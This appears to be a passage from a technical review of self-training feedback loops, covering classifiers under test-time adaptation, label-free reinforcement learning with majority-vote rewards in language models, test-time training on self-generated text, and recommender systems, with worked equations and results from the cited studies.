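*The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers* (Takahashi, 2022) analyzes self-training over many rounds. The data form two round clusters in a high-dimensional space. A linear classifier first learns from labeled examples. In each later round, it labels a new batch and trains on those labels until the loss reaches its minimum. A penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ keeps the weights $w$ small, but the constant term $B$ has no penalty.

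The equations describe the limit in which the number of dimensions and the number of examples grow together. Takahashi derived them with the replica method from statistical physics, which is not fully rigorous, but the results agreed well with simulations in 8,192 dimensions. The numerical study doesn't include distribution shift.

With soft labels and no penalty, the classifier already matches its own labels exactly, so it never changes. A small penalty $\lambda$ creates a small update, whose useful part is proportional to $\lambda$ and whose noise variance is proportional to $\lambda^2$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a hundred rounds add up to a useful change of about $100 \times 0.01 = 1$ but a noise variance of about $100 \times 0.0001 = 0.01$, in arbitrary units. Many small updates can therefore improve a classifier even though some of its labels are wrong.

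Takahashi measures the improvement with $M$, the squared cosine of the angle between the weights and the line joining the cluster centers. As $\lambda$ approaches zero,

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = C\,M\,(1-M)$$

where $t$ is $\lambda$ times the number of rounds. If $C$ stays positive, which is an assumption, any initial $M$ above zero grows toward the ideal value of 1. With squared loss, an $M$ of 0.2 becomes 0.83 after three units of the natural time scale and 0.97 after five.

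Kumar and colleagues' guarantee requires hard labels, but in Takahashi's analysis soft labels are essential over many rounds. Takahashi's results for a few rounds are closer to Kumar's, because large updates on confident, nearly hard labels work best. For squared loss, the solution holds only if each batch has more examples than the data have dimensions.

Unequal class sizes can still ruin a classifier whose weights point in the right direction. With squared loss, the penalty shrinks the weights, but $B$ changes to keep the average score constant. For example, the minority class might make up 20% of the data, with cluster centers at $-1$ and $1$ and a standard deviation of 0.75. If the weight along the line between the centers starts at 1 and $B$ starts at $-0.4$, Takahashi's solution gives the following values.

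| Time | Weight | $B$ | Boundary | Minority inputs labeled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.40 | 0.40 | 79% |
| 1 | 0.37 | −0.78 | 2.12 | 7% |
| 2 | 0.14 | −0.92 | 6.79 | almost none |

The average score stays at $-1$ throughout. As the weight shrinks, more of that average comes from $B$, which is the same for every input, and the boundary moves past the minority cluster. Overall accuracy falls only from 93% to 80%, even though the model no longer predicts the minority class.

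Unlike Hoang and colleagues' theory, this analysis derives the loss from the updates instead of imposing wrong labels. However, the cause is specific to a penalty that shrinks the weights toward zero. Tent has no such penalty, and EATA's pulls the weights toward their source values. Takahashi also found that keeping $B$ at its initial value and gradually hardening the soft labels together made self-training almost as accurate as training on true labels, even with a 20% minority. But fixing $B$ helps only if its initial value still suits the data, and it may not after a distribution shift.

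### How long recovery takes after a shift

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, ask how many updates a model needs to recover from a shift. They distinguish the task loss $\ell$, which depends on the true labels, from the proxy loss $\psi$ that a method can calculate without them, such as entropy. Their central assumption is that the gradients of the two losses are aligned:

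$$\nabla\psi \cdot \nabla\ell \ge \alpha\,\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert^2 - \zeta$$

A larger $\alpha$ means that lowering the proxy loss lowers the task loss more, while $\zeta$ allows for some misalignment. This relationship must hold throughout a region around the source weights, the proxy loss must curve upward everywhere in that region, and the model's weights must never leave it.

The target is the task loss at the point in this region where the proxy loss is lowest. Recovery complexity, $\tau$, is the number of updates after which the probability that the task loss exceeds this target by more than $\epsilon$ stays at or below $\delta$.

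The method they analyze predicts a batch, takes one gradient step on the proxy loss with a fixed learning rate, and moves on. This is close to Tent's weight updates, but has no EMA teacher, memory, filter or reset. If $\zeta$ is small enough and the learning rate suits the target, its recovery time is at most of the order

$$\frac{C_\phi}{B\,\alpha^2\,\epsilon}\,\log\frac{\Delta_W+\epsilon}{\epsilon}$$

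Here $B$ is the batch size, $\Delta_W$ limits the size of the shift, and $C_\phi$ grows as neighboring inputs become more alike. At $C_\phi = 5$, a batch of 64 is equivalent to about 13 independent images. In a one-dimensional simulation, raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.2 cut the recovery time from 77 updates to 19, close to the predicted factor of four.

Zhou and colleagues also prove a lower bound for every method that learns only from noisy gradients of the proxy loss:

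$$\tau \ge \text{constant} \times \frac{C_\phi}{B\,\alpha\,\big(\sqrt{\zeta+2\alpha\epsilon}+\sqrt{\zeta}\big)^2}$$

With $\zeta = 0$, this matches the upper bound apart from the logarithm, so no such method could recover much faster than the simple one. Misalignment weakens the lower bound. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, raising $\zeta$ from 0 to 0.01 lowers the minimum time from 125 to 48, in units of the constant times $C_\phi/B$. The formula therefore doesn't show that misalignment keeps the error above some minimum, although Zhou and colleagues interpret it that way.

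Zhou and colleagues make a similar claim about the upper bound, which requires $\zeta/(\alpha\mu) \le \epsilon\delta/2$, where $\mu$ measures how strongly the losses curve. They say no method can guarantee recovery if this condition fails, but their proof shows only that the condition is enough for the simple method to succeed.

The definition of recovery is also a problem, because it counts a model that calls every patch normal as fully recovered if that model has the lowest entropy near the source weights. In effect, the theory excludes such severe failures when $\zeta$ is small by assuming that the minimum of the proxy loss nearly minimizes the task loss. The proxy loss has zero gradient at its minimum, so $\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert^2$ is at most $\zeta/\alpha$ there. Together with the assumed curvature, this keeps the task loss at that point within $\zeta/(2\alpha\mu)$ of its minimum in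 the region.

It also says little about damage that builds up over several shifts. For a whole stream, Zhou and colleagues bound the share of updates at which the model misses its target by

$$\delta + \frac{(K+1)\,\tau}{T}$$

where $K$ is the number of shifts and $T$ the number of updates. With nine shifts in 10,000 updates, a recovery time of 200 and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 25%. But the theorem assumes that the model recovers after every shift. A model that becomes harder to repair each time would violate that assumption.

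Their experiments with Tent on real images are more informative about failure. They used true labels to compare the entropy gradient with the task-loss gradient on ImageNet-C as they made the streams more class-correlated. They measured alignment as the dot product of the two gradients divided by the squared length of the task gradient.

| Class correlation | Alignment | Change in accuracy, in points | Corruptions improved |
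|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.171 | +14.66 | 15 of 15 |
| Weak | 0.157 | +13.65 | 15 of 15 |
| Stronger | 0.090 | +3.61 | 12 of 15 |
| Strongest | −0.028 | −12.65 | 0 of 15 |

Accuracy fell when the average alignment became negative, as the theory suggests, but part of the drop could come from Tent's batch statistics rather than its weight updates. Across data sets, the size of the alignment is a poor guide to how much accuracy changes. The alignment was 0.066 on CIFAR-10-C, where accuracy rose by 22.96 points, and 0.705 on CIFAR-100-C, where accuracy rose by 14.13 points.

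### What a prediction for a real network would need

To predict a runaway like the one in the receiver example, a developer would need to know how much the classes overlap after the shift and how often the model confuses them. The developer can measure both for the source model on labeled source data, but the shift changes them and every update can change them again.

To apply the theory of gradual self-training, we would need to know how far each class moves compared with the margin. In an image classifier, we would have to measure that distance in the network's features, which the updates also change. Even then, an upper limit on the error could only show that a stream is safe. Predicting failure would require a lower limit on the error for the actual sequence of shifts, like the one Kumar and colleagues proved for their constructed data.

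Takahashi's equations would have to cover several trained layers and much smaller batches. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 final features, so a batch of 64 has about 0.03 examples per feature, far below the ratio of 1 that the squared-loss solution requires. The equations would also have to replace the shrinking penalty with the updates that TTA methods use.

The alignment that Zhou and colleagues measured is the easiest of these quantities to test, although it needs some labels. Researchers could set aside a small labeled sample for each condition in a CCC run and use it to measure the alignment every few hundred updates. The alignment would be a useful warning if it regularly turned negative before accuracy fell. If it turned negative only afterward, it would be another symptom of the decline, like the weight growth that Press and colleagues observed.

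## Language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

Language models can learn from unlabeled questions much as classifiers learn from unlabeled images. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by sampling from its predicted probabilities, so it may answer the same question differently on different attempts. Reinforcement learning scores such attempts and makes high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics, the score usually depends on whether the final answer matches a known correct one. Label-free reinforcement learning replaces the known answer with a majority vote:

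1. The model writes several solutions to a question.
2. The program extracts the final answer from each solution and treats the most common one as correct.
3. A solution gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the majority and 0 if it doesn't.
4. An update makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose eight solutions end in 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 15, 15 and 8. The five that match the majority answer get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0, so the average is 0.625. The update then raises the probability of each of the five with a weight of 0.375 and lowers the probability of each of the other three with a weight of 0.625. It uses the majority answer as a hard pseudo-label, whether or not 12 is correct.

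### Early gains

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained open models on benchmark questions without the answers, then tested them on the same questions. For each question, they took the majority answer from 64 solutions and trained on 32 of those solutions. AIME and AMC are American school mathematics competitions, MATH-500 consists of 500 competition problems, and GPQA of graduate-level science questions. The table shows the percentage of correct solutions before and after training.

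| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark also raised its scores on the others, so the model had not just memorized answers. Some of the gain may come from shorter solutions. When Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller model on only the easiest MATH-500 questions, accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% while the average length fell from 2,339 tokens to 624. The limit was 3,072 tokens, so many of the solutions written before training may have been cut off before reaching an answer.

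The gains on AIME are surprising because the majority answer was correct for only 37% of the questions at the start. Even so, 92% of the rewards were correct, because when the majority answer is wrong, any other wrong answer still correctly gets a reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". If a wrong majority answer has a share $p_m$ of the solutions and the true answer has a share $p_t$, the share of correct rewards is $1 - p_m - p_t$, which is high as long as the wrong answers are scattered.

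But the 92% figure makes the rewards look safer than they are. When the majority answer is wrong, every solution that gets a reward of 1 is wrong. The protection also disappears as the model becomes more consistent. If 90% of the solutions give the same wrong answer, at most 10% of the rewards are correct.

### Declines that depend on the number of questions

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on larger sets of questions and tested it on separate competition problems. Accuracy roughly doubled at its peak with each of the three training sets. With the largest, DAPO (17,398 questions), it peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then fell sharply. Each update used 16 questions, so the model had seen at most 9,600 when accuracy began to fall, and no question had needed to repeat.

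As accuracy fell, the reward suddenly rose. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This earns the full reward because the answers all agree, just as a constant confident prediction has zero entropy. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model whose reasoning steps were correct but whose final answer was "0", matching its other attempts.

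In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO, varying the number of questions but always running 600 updates with 32 questions each. Training was stable with 32 or 128 questions. With 512 or more, the reward kept rising while fewer of the rewards were correct. They repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, and every run with 512 questions failed while none with 32 did.

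Training length can't explain this difference. Repetition alone can't either, since the model saw each question in the smallest set 600 times and each question in the largest about once. He et al. suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 updates, the model trained on 512 questions had moved about twice as far in KL divergence from its original predictions as the one trained on 32.

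Another experiment used 32 questions for which the original model's majority answer was almost always wrong. The model became consistent in its wrong answers, but its scores on AIME and AMC improved. Reinforcing wrong pseudo-labels therefore doesn't necessarily ruin a language model's performance on other questions.

On the full set, tuning only delayed the decline, to about 1,000 updates at best. The choice of model mattered more than tuning. Llama-3.1-8B failed within 40 updates and Qwen2.5-1.5B within 200, while more than 80% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's rewards stayed correct throughout. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which was trained on mathematics, stayed stable over long runs with majority voting.

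### Why single questions are not enough

He and colleagues prove that training on majority votes makes the first majority answer to a question ever more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains an earlier version of this result. If an update went all the way to the best policy for the current rewards, it would change the majority's probability from $p$ to

$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

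where $\beta$ is the strength of a penalty on moving away from the current model. At $\beta = 1$, a probability of 0.60 becomes 0.80. Real updates go only part of the way, but repeating them has the same effect, which the paper calls sharpening.

The proof assumes that the majority answer to each question never changes. Accuracy on the training questions would then approach, but not exceed, the share of questions whose first majority answer was correct, and two questions with different majority answers could not end up with the same answer. But Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC until its average accuracy was more than 20 points above the accuracy of its original majority answers, and Shafayat and colleagues' model ended up giving the same answer to nearly every question.

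The likely reason is that training on one question changes the answers to others. He et al. observed this when they used an entropy-based reward to train a model separately on each of six questions for which the highest-reward solution was mostly wrong. The model's answers to two other questions changed from wrong to right. The same effect could also spread wrong answers.

### A race between separate and shared updates

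*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) uses this influence to explain why collapse depends on the number of questions. The simplest case has one question with two answers, A and B. Let $p$ be the probability of A and $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ its logit, which is zero when both answers are equally likely.

The program samples three answers and rewards the majority. Each rewarded A pushes $z$ up by $1-p$ and each rewarded B pushes it down by $p$, and the update averages these pushes over the three samples. A two-to-one majority for A contributes $3p^2(1-p) \times \frac{2}{3}(1-p) = 2p^2(1-p)^2$ to the average push. A two-to-one majority for B contributes the same amount in the other direction, so the two cancel. Only unanimous samples remain:

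$$F = p^3(1-p) - (1-p)^3p = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This drift is always toward the answer that is already more probable. It grows until $p$ is about 0.79 (a logit of 1.32), then shrinks.

So if several questions are evenly split between A and B, a small shift of all the logits toward A grows below this peak and shrinks above it, as it did under entropy minimization.

Ding then gives each of $N$ questions a parameter of its own, $u_i$, and adds one shared parameter, $v$:

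$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

The coupling $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared parameter's effect on each answer. In a language model, $v$ could represent a preference for short answers or for a particular number. Each update uses a random batch of questions, so $u_i$ changes only when question $i$ comes up, while $v$ changes every time. With step size $\eta$, the average change per update is

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

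where $\langle F\rangle$ is the average drift over all questions. The first term sharpens each question separately and gets weaker as $N$ grows. The second moves all the answers together and doesn't depend directly on $N$.

If half of the logits start at $a$ and half at $-a$, the average drift is zero. A small shared shift $w$ changes it to about $F'(a)\,w$, where $F'$ is the slope of $F$. The shift and the size of the logits then change at the rates

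$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \eta\lambda^2F'(a)\,w, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(a)$$

The shift grows while $a$ is below 1.32 and shrinks once $a$ is above it. Collapse depends on whether the shift can overturn the answers before separate sharpening carries the questions past that point. Dividing the first rate by the second gives

$$\frac{d\log w}{da} = \lambda^2N\,\frac{F'(a)}{F(a)}$$

Adding this up from the starting logit $a$ to 1.32, where the drift has its maximum of 0.096, gives the total growth of $\log w$:

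$$\Lambda = \lambda^2N\,\log\frac{0.096}{F(a)}$$

Suppose random sampling starts the shared shift at a small size $\delta$. It overturns the minority answers if it grows to about 1, so $\Lambda$ has to reach roughly $\log(1/\delta)$. The critical number of questions is therefore

$$N_c \approx \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\log[0.096/F(a)]}$$

With more questions, each one takes longer to sharpen, so the shared shift has more time to grow.

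The theory gives only a rough value for $\delta$. In simulations, collapse began at a $\Lambda$ of about 2.6, so the shift had to grow about 13-fold. With a starting logit of 0.5, as in the table's simulations, the drift is 0.058 and the logarithm in the denominator is 0.514, so $N_c \approx 2.6/(0.514\,\lambda^2)$.

| Coupling $\lambda$ | $N_c$ from the formula | $N_c$ in simulation |
|---|---|---|
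| 0.28 | about 65 | 60 |
| 0.1 | about 500 | 536 |
| 0.035 | about 4,100 | 5,750 |

Ding fitted the value 2.6 to these and similar simulations, so the table tests how $N_c$ changes with the coupling, not the overall level of $N_c$. The formula underestimates $N_c$ when the coupling is weak, probably because a weakly coupled parameter also picks up less noise and must grow more to overturn the answers.

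In the simulations with a coupling of 0.1, the majority answer was initially correct for 80% of the questions. Accuracy stayed near 80% below the critical number, but above it accuracy fell to 50% while the reward approached 1. The answers to questions that started with logits of 1.4 or more never changed, even when training lasted ten times as long.

The theory fits experiments with language models. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the easiest third of DAPO for three passes, about as many updates as one pass through the full set, and saw no collapse. Selecting the questions with the largest majorities, which doesn't require labels, also worked. A coupling between about 0.1 and 0.2 would place the critical number between 128 and 512, as in He and colleagues' experiments. But Ding did not measure the coupling in any language model, and those experiments used more samples per question, which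 changes the formula.

### Tests in a small Transformer

Ding tested the theory on a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models. The model received six digits and decided whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. After brief training with labels, it learned from majority votes among three sampled answers.

The plain network often collapsed, and did so more often with more questions. In one setting, none of six runs collapsed with 16 questions, while all six did with 512 or more. A second version subtracts the network's score for the input with its halves swapped, which cancels any shift that is the same for all inputs. None of this version's 168 runs collapsed, but 335 of 336 did after Ding added back a strong shared parameter.

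The first of these results follows partly from the design. If the second version answers A for some input, it must answer B when the halves are swapped, so it can't favor one answer across all possible inputs. The runs with the added parameter are better evidence that a shared shift causes this kind of collapse.

Ding also tried to predict the outcomes from the initial network by measuring how much an update on one input would change the scores of others. Simulations using these measurements matched the majority outcome in 71% of 154 combinations of setting and number of questions, slightly less than the 73% that always predicting collapse would have achieved. The average predicted probability of collapse was 46%, but 71% of the runs collapsed. In one setting, the theory predicted almost no growth of the shared shift, yet 17 of 42 runs collapsed.

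The predictions were better at ranking risk. In 87% of pairs made up of one run that collapsed and one that didn't, the collapsed run had the higher predicted risk. Much of this accuracy came from correctly predicting that the second version without the shared parameter was safe. Part of the error arose because training changed how strongly inputs affected each other. These changes were small in the plain networks, so they don't explain why the theory underestimated those networks' risk.

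A final test added a reward for variety, the entropy of the average prediction over a batch. According to the theory, a weight above 0.5 should stop the shared shift from growing. Seven of eight runs collapsed without this reward, and none of 24 did with a weight of 0.5 or more, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network gave both answers about equally often and with high confidence, following an arbitrary rule. Ding attributes this to other shared directions, which push some inputs toward A and others toward B, leaving the overall balance unchanged.

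### Rewarding wrong answers

When the majority answer is wrong, majority voting rewards it and fails to reward any correct solutions. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, compared the effects of these two errors by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on synthetic arithmetic problems. They started with correct rewards and introduced errors in controlled proportions.

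For the same total amount of error, accuracy ended lower when more of the errors were rewards for wrong answers. Suppose two of eight solutions are correct and the program makes one error. If it fails to reward one of the correct solutions, the average reward is 0.125, and every wrong solution still gets a downward push of 0.125. If it instead rewards both correct solutions and one wrong one, the average is 0.375, and the rewarded wrong solution gets an upward push of 0.625, making that answer more likely.

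Majority voting tends to make the more harmful error of rewarding wrong solutions. When the majority answer is wrong, voting rewards the share $p_m$ of solutions that give it and denies a reward to the share $p_t$ that are correct. Because the majority answer is the most common, $p_m$ is at least as large as $p_t$. When Tan and colleagues trained with majority votes, the errors grew and shifted further toward rewarding wrong answers.

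They also varied how closely the rewards followed the model's own predictions. A closer link improved results when the majority vote was correct and did more damage when it was wrong. Combining votes from several models weakened the link, and accuracy was 6.2% higher than with the best method in which a model rewarded itself.

### What carries over from classifiers

Fixed labels stabilize both classifiers and language models. In either, errors that shift many predictions in the same direction can do more damage than the same number of unrelated errors. High starting confidence protected the simulated questions in Ding's model for the same reason it stabilized predictions in the batch of ten.

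Other explanations for the collapse of classifiers don't apply to these language models. The models don't normalize features across a batch, so unrepresentative batch statistics can't cause their decline. They can also start with many wrong answers without a distribution shift, because the questions are hard.

Class balance has no direct counterpart either. Giving every class an equal share of pseudo-labels helped classifiers on ImageNet-C, but a set of mathematics questions has no fixed list of answers to balance. The rewards can also fail in more ways because the model writes the whole text. In experiments by He and colleagues, rewarding a solution's total probability led to very short solutions, and entropy-based rewards led to repetitive text.

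RoTTA failed after several passes through the same images, while language models stayed stable through hundreds of passes over a few questions. The size of the data sets may explain the difference. Hoang and colleagues' streams had at least 75,000 images per pass, and He and colleagues' stable sets had at most 128 questions. When all the sampled answers to a question agree, every reward equals the average and the update is zero, so a small set can soon stop changing the model. Training a classifier for a fixed number of updates on sets of 32 to 16,384 images would show whether it also becomes unstable above a certain set size.

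## Systems that train on data they have influenced

A classifier that updates itself on test data generates its own labels, but its updates don't affect which images arrive next. Similarly, a language model trained on the majority vote among its own answers doesn't choose the questions. In other systems, each update changes the model's future inputs as well as their labels, which adds another path for feedback. An agent's actions affect what it observes next, and a recommender's suggestions affect what people can click on. A language model that learns from its own text can produce all of its later training data.

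### A language model that learns from its own text

A language model can attend to only a limited amount of text. Test-time training stores information from older text in the weights instead. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (Luo, Li and Ghanem, 2026) studies TTT-E2E, a family of models whose original training prepares them for such updates. The smallest version can attend to the previous 8,192 tokens. After every chunk of 1,024 tokens, one gradient step trains part of the network to predict that chunk better.

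Each run began with about 8,000 tokens from a book, and the model then generated 105 chunks of text. In one version, the model kept the update from every generated chunk, while in the control it read its own text in the same way but discarded the updates. At intervals, the researchers tested how well both versions predicted later passages from the same book. They restored the earlier state after each test so that testing couldn't affect the run.

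The loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A rise of 1 nat means that the geometric mean probability of the right token falls by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. The table shows how much more the loss rose when the model kept its updates.

| Parameters | Added loss, in nats | Factor by which the typical probability fell |
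|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 3.01 | 20 |
| 760 million | 6.00 | about 400 |
| 3 billion | 0.40 | 1.5 |

The two versions stayed close for roughly the first 8,000 generated tokens before the damage appeared, so a short test would have missed it. There was no clear trend with model size, and the larger models also had different training histories.

When a model trains on tokens drawn from its own full probabilities $p_c$, the average target $q_c$ equals $p_c$, so the average push on each score, $q_c - p_c$, is zero. But text generators often leave out unlikely tokens. In these runs, the model sampled only from the most likely tokens that together had 95% of the probability. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. The model never samples the third, and it samples the other two 63% and 37% of the time. The average pushes are then about 0.03, 0.02 and −0.05, so training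 makes the rare token even less likely.

Sampling from the full probabilities reduced the final gap in the smallest model from 3.01 nats to 1.45, but the loss was rising faster at the end of the run than with the usual sampling. Leaving out unlikely tokens therefore adds to the damage but isn't necessary for it. The zero average applies only to a very small step in a fixed context. A real update uses one sampled chunk, so the peculiarities of that chunk also affect the weights.

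### Separating the text from the learning

To find out what caused the damage, Luo and colleagues first had a frozen copy of the model write all the text while a separate copy learned from it, much as a frozen teacher labels data for a classifier. Using the frozen copy removed 98.3% of the added loss at 125 million parameters and 98.8% at 760 million. The learning copy still trained on generated text and made just as many updates, so neither the fact that the text was generated nor the number of updates can explain the damage.

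How far the weights moved can't explain the harm either. In a similar test with the smallest model, training on the frozen copy's text changed the weights by 1.39% of their original size, compared with 0.86% in the harmful loop. Training on the book itself changed them by 1.76% and improved prediction by 0.35 nats.

Freezing the writer also kept its text varied, whereas the model's final output in the harmful loop was almost entirely repetition. The damage could therefore have come from reading bad text, learning from it, or both. To separate these, the researchers recorded text from failing runs and gave it to models that had adapted to other books. Reading the text without learning from it added 1.61 nats to the smallest model's loss on human text. Reading and learning from it added 3.87 nats, so the weight updates added a further 2.27 nats of damage. At 3 billion parameters, learning added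 0.19 nats beyond reading.

This experiment is close to the one missing for classifiers, in which a second model would learn from labels recorded while the first one got worse. The recorded text severely damaged a model that had no influence over it, so in these language models, feedback can do much of its harm by making the training data worse. It is still unclear whether feedback also does harm in another way, because the live and replayed runs contained different text.

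A third comparison isolated the effect of single updates. The researchers copied a model just before a generated chunk, let both copies read the chunk, and kept the update in only one of them. The table shows how keeping the update changed the smallest model's loss, in nats.

| What happened to earlier updates | Change on the generated chunk | Change on the next human passage |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, with the model writing its own text | −0.0354 | +0.0381 |
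| Discarded | −0.1374 | +0.0045 |
| Kept, with a frozen copy writing the text | −0.1449 | +0.0018 |

In every case, the update improved prediction of the text it came from and worsened prediction of new text, which the training loss does not measure. Inside the loop, one more update raised the loss on new text by 0.006 nats at the first generated chunk and by 0.113 nats at the 97th. When earlier updates were discarded, the increase stayed below 0.007 nats. Both the weights and the text had changed by the 97th chunk, so the larger increase there reflects their combined effect.

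Conflicting gradients may explain this. After a run with discarded updates, the gradient for a generated chunk was almost perpendicular to the gradient for the next human passage, with an average cosine of −0.005 in the smallest model. After a run inside the loop, the average was −0.093, so the two gradients tended to conflict. Individual updates also tended to do more damage when the conflict was greater. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that classifiers lost accuracy when the entropy gradient opposed the gradient of the true loss.

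A few runs account for most of the late damage. Another replay test measured the damage from learning on 24 recorded streams, using three receiving models for each. At the last position tested, the average damage was 0.75 nats, but the median was 0.006. All 12 values above 0.5 nats came from the same four streams.

### How often real text has to arrive

Another experiment replaced some of the generated chunks with human text. It used longer books, on which the added loss without any replacement was 1.19 nats. The table is sorted by the longest uninterrupted run of generated chunks.

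| Human chunks out of 105 | Longest run of generated chunks | Added loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 33, evenly spaced | 3 | 0.07 |
| 21, evenly spaced | 4 | 0.08 |
| 11, evenly spaced | 8 | 0.44 |
| 33, in groups | 12 | 0.72 |
| 5, evenly spaced | 17 | 1.03 |
| None | 105 | 1.19 |

The longest stretch without human text predicts the damage better than the total amount of human text does. Grouping 33 human chunks together left more damage than spacing out 11. Some of the benefit comes from the model just reading human text. In a separate test, letting the model read occasional human chunks without training on them lowered the final loss by 1.57 nats, compared with leaving those places empty.

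If the damage comes from updates that don't help with new text, rejecting those updates should prevent it. Luo and colleagues kept an update only if it didn't raise the loss on a separate human passage. In the smallest model, 22 of 936 updates from generated text passed this test, and the final gap fell from 3.18 nats to 0.07. When the whole stream was human text, the test accepted 89 of 113 updates. Resetting the weights every eight chunks also kept the gap small, at 0.17 nats, but it lost more than half of what the model would have gained from learning on human text.

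The loss also rose when the researchers used Adam, a standard optimizer, to update four of the weight matrices in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, so TTT-E2E's special training isn't the cause. At a learning rate of 0.0001, keeping updates from the model's own text raised the loss by 1.23 nats, while updates from human text lowered it by 0.17. At 0.00001, updates from its own text did no clear damage (0.03 nats, with an interval that includes zero), and human text still lowered the loss by 0.14. Smaller steps kept most of the benefit of human text, but the runs were too short to show whether they prevent the decline or only postpone it.

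The evidence is narrow despite the number of experiments. The main comparison covers only six books, and each test passage comes from the same book as the opening text. No experiment used the frozen writer at 3 billion parameters, where the damage was smallest and the explanation is therefore least certain.

### Agents that update during a task

An agent is a system that uses a language model to choose a series of actions. In *No Time Like the Present*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) updated agents during a task. One of their benchmarks, ALFWorld, describes household tasks in text and allows 50 steps for each. Every five steps, they trained a small set of added weights on the agent's latest message, the latest observation, or a summary of the task so far. They discarded these weights when the task ended.

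Even the observations depend on the model, because they follow from its actions. An agent that keeps opening the same empty drawer will keep seeing descriptions of that drawer. Training on them could then make it more likely to open the drawer again. Wang, Hao and colleagues call this a repeated self-training loop. To weaken it, they multiply each token's loss by

$$\max\left(0.05,\ \frac{1}{1+f}\right)$$

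where $f$ counts how often a three-token phrase containing that token appeared in earlier updates. If the phrase has appeared four times, the token counts for a fifth as much as a new one.

The table shows the percentage of ALFWorld tasks that two models completed when they trained on their own messages.

| Model | No updates | Plain updates | Less weight on repeated phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 22.4 | 22.1 | 24.3 |
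| Qwen3.5-9B | 50.7 | 53.1 | 55.7 |

Plain updates did little harm on average, never lowering the success rate by more than 0.7 points across three models and all three kinds of training text. On failed tasks, they moved the model much further from its original predictions than the weighted version did, but distance alone doesn't show damage. Repetition alone doesn't establish the loop either, because agents can also get stuck without updates. In tasks that an agent failed without updates but completed with the weighted method, the agent without updates eventually repeated more than 80% of its text.

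A 50-step task allows only about ten updates before the weights are reset. Luo and colleagues instead kept an agent's updates across 274 ALFWorld tasks. Without updates, the agent completed 86.8% of the last 134 tasks. When it kept every update, two of three runs completed none of those 134 tasks, and the third completed 83%. When the updates were twice as large, two runs again completed none. The two studies also used different models and step sizes, so the difference in their results can't be attributed to the resets alone.

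On WebShop, a simulated online store, the same loop lowered the share of perfectly completed purchases from 16.0% to 10.5%. When a frozen copy of the agent chose the actions it learned from, the share was 18.0%. The loop still raised the average score, which gives credit for partly suitable purchases, from 0.33 to 0.44, because the agent got better at finding roughly the right product.

### Recommenders that shape the clicks they learn from

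A recommender learns from clicks, but people can click only on what it shows them, and what they see may change what they like. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, modeled this second effect. A user's interest in an item is a number $\mu$, and the probability of a click is $\phi(\mu) = 1/(1+e^{-\mu})$. A click changes the interest by $\delta$, and a missed click changes it by $-\delta$. The expected change each time the item appears is therefore

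$$\delta\,\phi(\mu) - \delta\,\big(1-\phi(\mu)\big) = \delta\,\big(2\phi(\mu)-1\big)$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, an interest of 1 rises by about 0.005 on average and an interest of −1 falls by the same amount. If the system keeps showing the item, the user's interest keeps moving away from zero. The paper claims that this happens to every item in its simulation, but about half of the items have a negative $\delta$. For those items, a click lowers the user's interest, and the formula moves it back toward zero.

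In the simulation, the recommender showed a user 5 of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Four of the five selection rules soon narrowed to the same few items, the ones that clicks reinforced most. Only random selection avoided this, though the user's interests still drifted slowly. One of the four rules that narrowed had access to the user's exact interests at every step. A recommender can therefore drive its data to an extreme even with no errors about the user, unlike a classifier that confirms its own mistakes.

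To keep interests within limits, the system must not show any item too often, so it needs a steady supply of new ones. If it shows five items per step and no item may appear more than 100 times, it needs a new item every 20 steps on average. In the simulation, when the supply grew in proportion to time, the rules that tried unfamiliar items stabilized, but the rule that always showed the user's current favorites did not.

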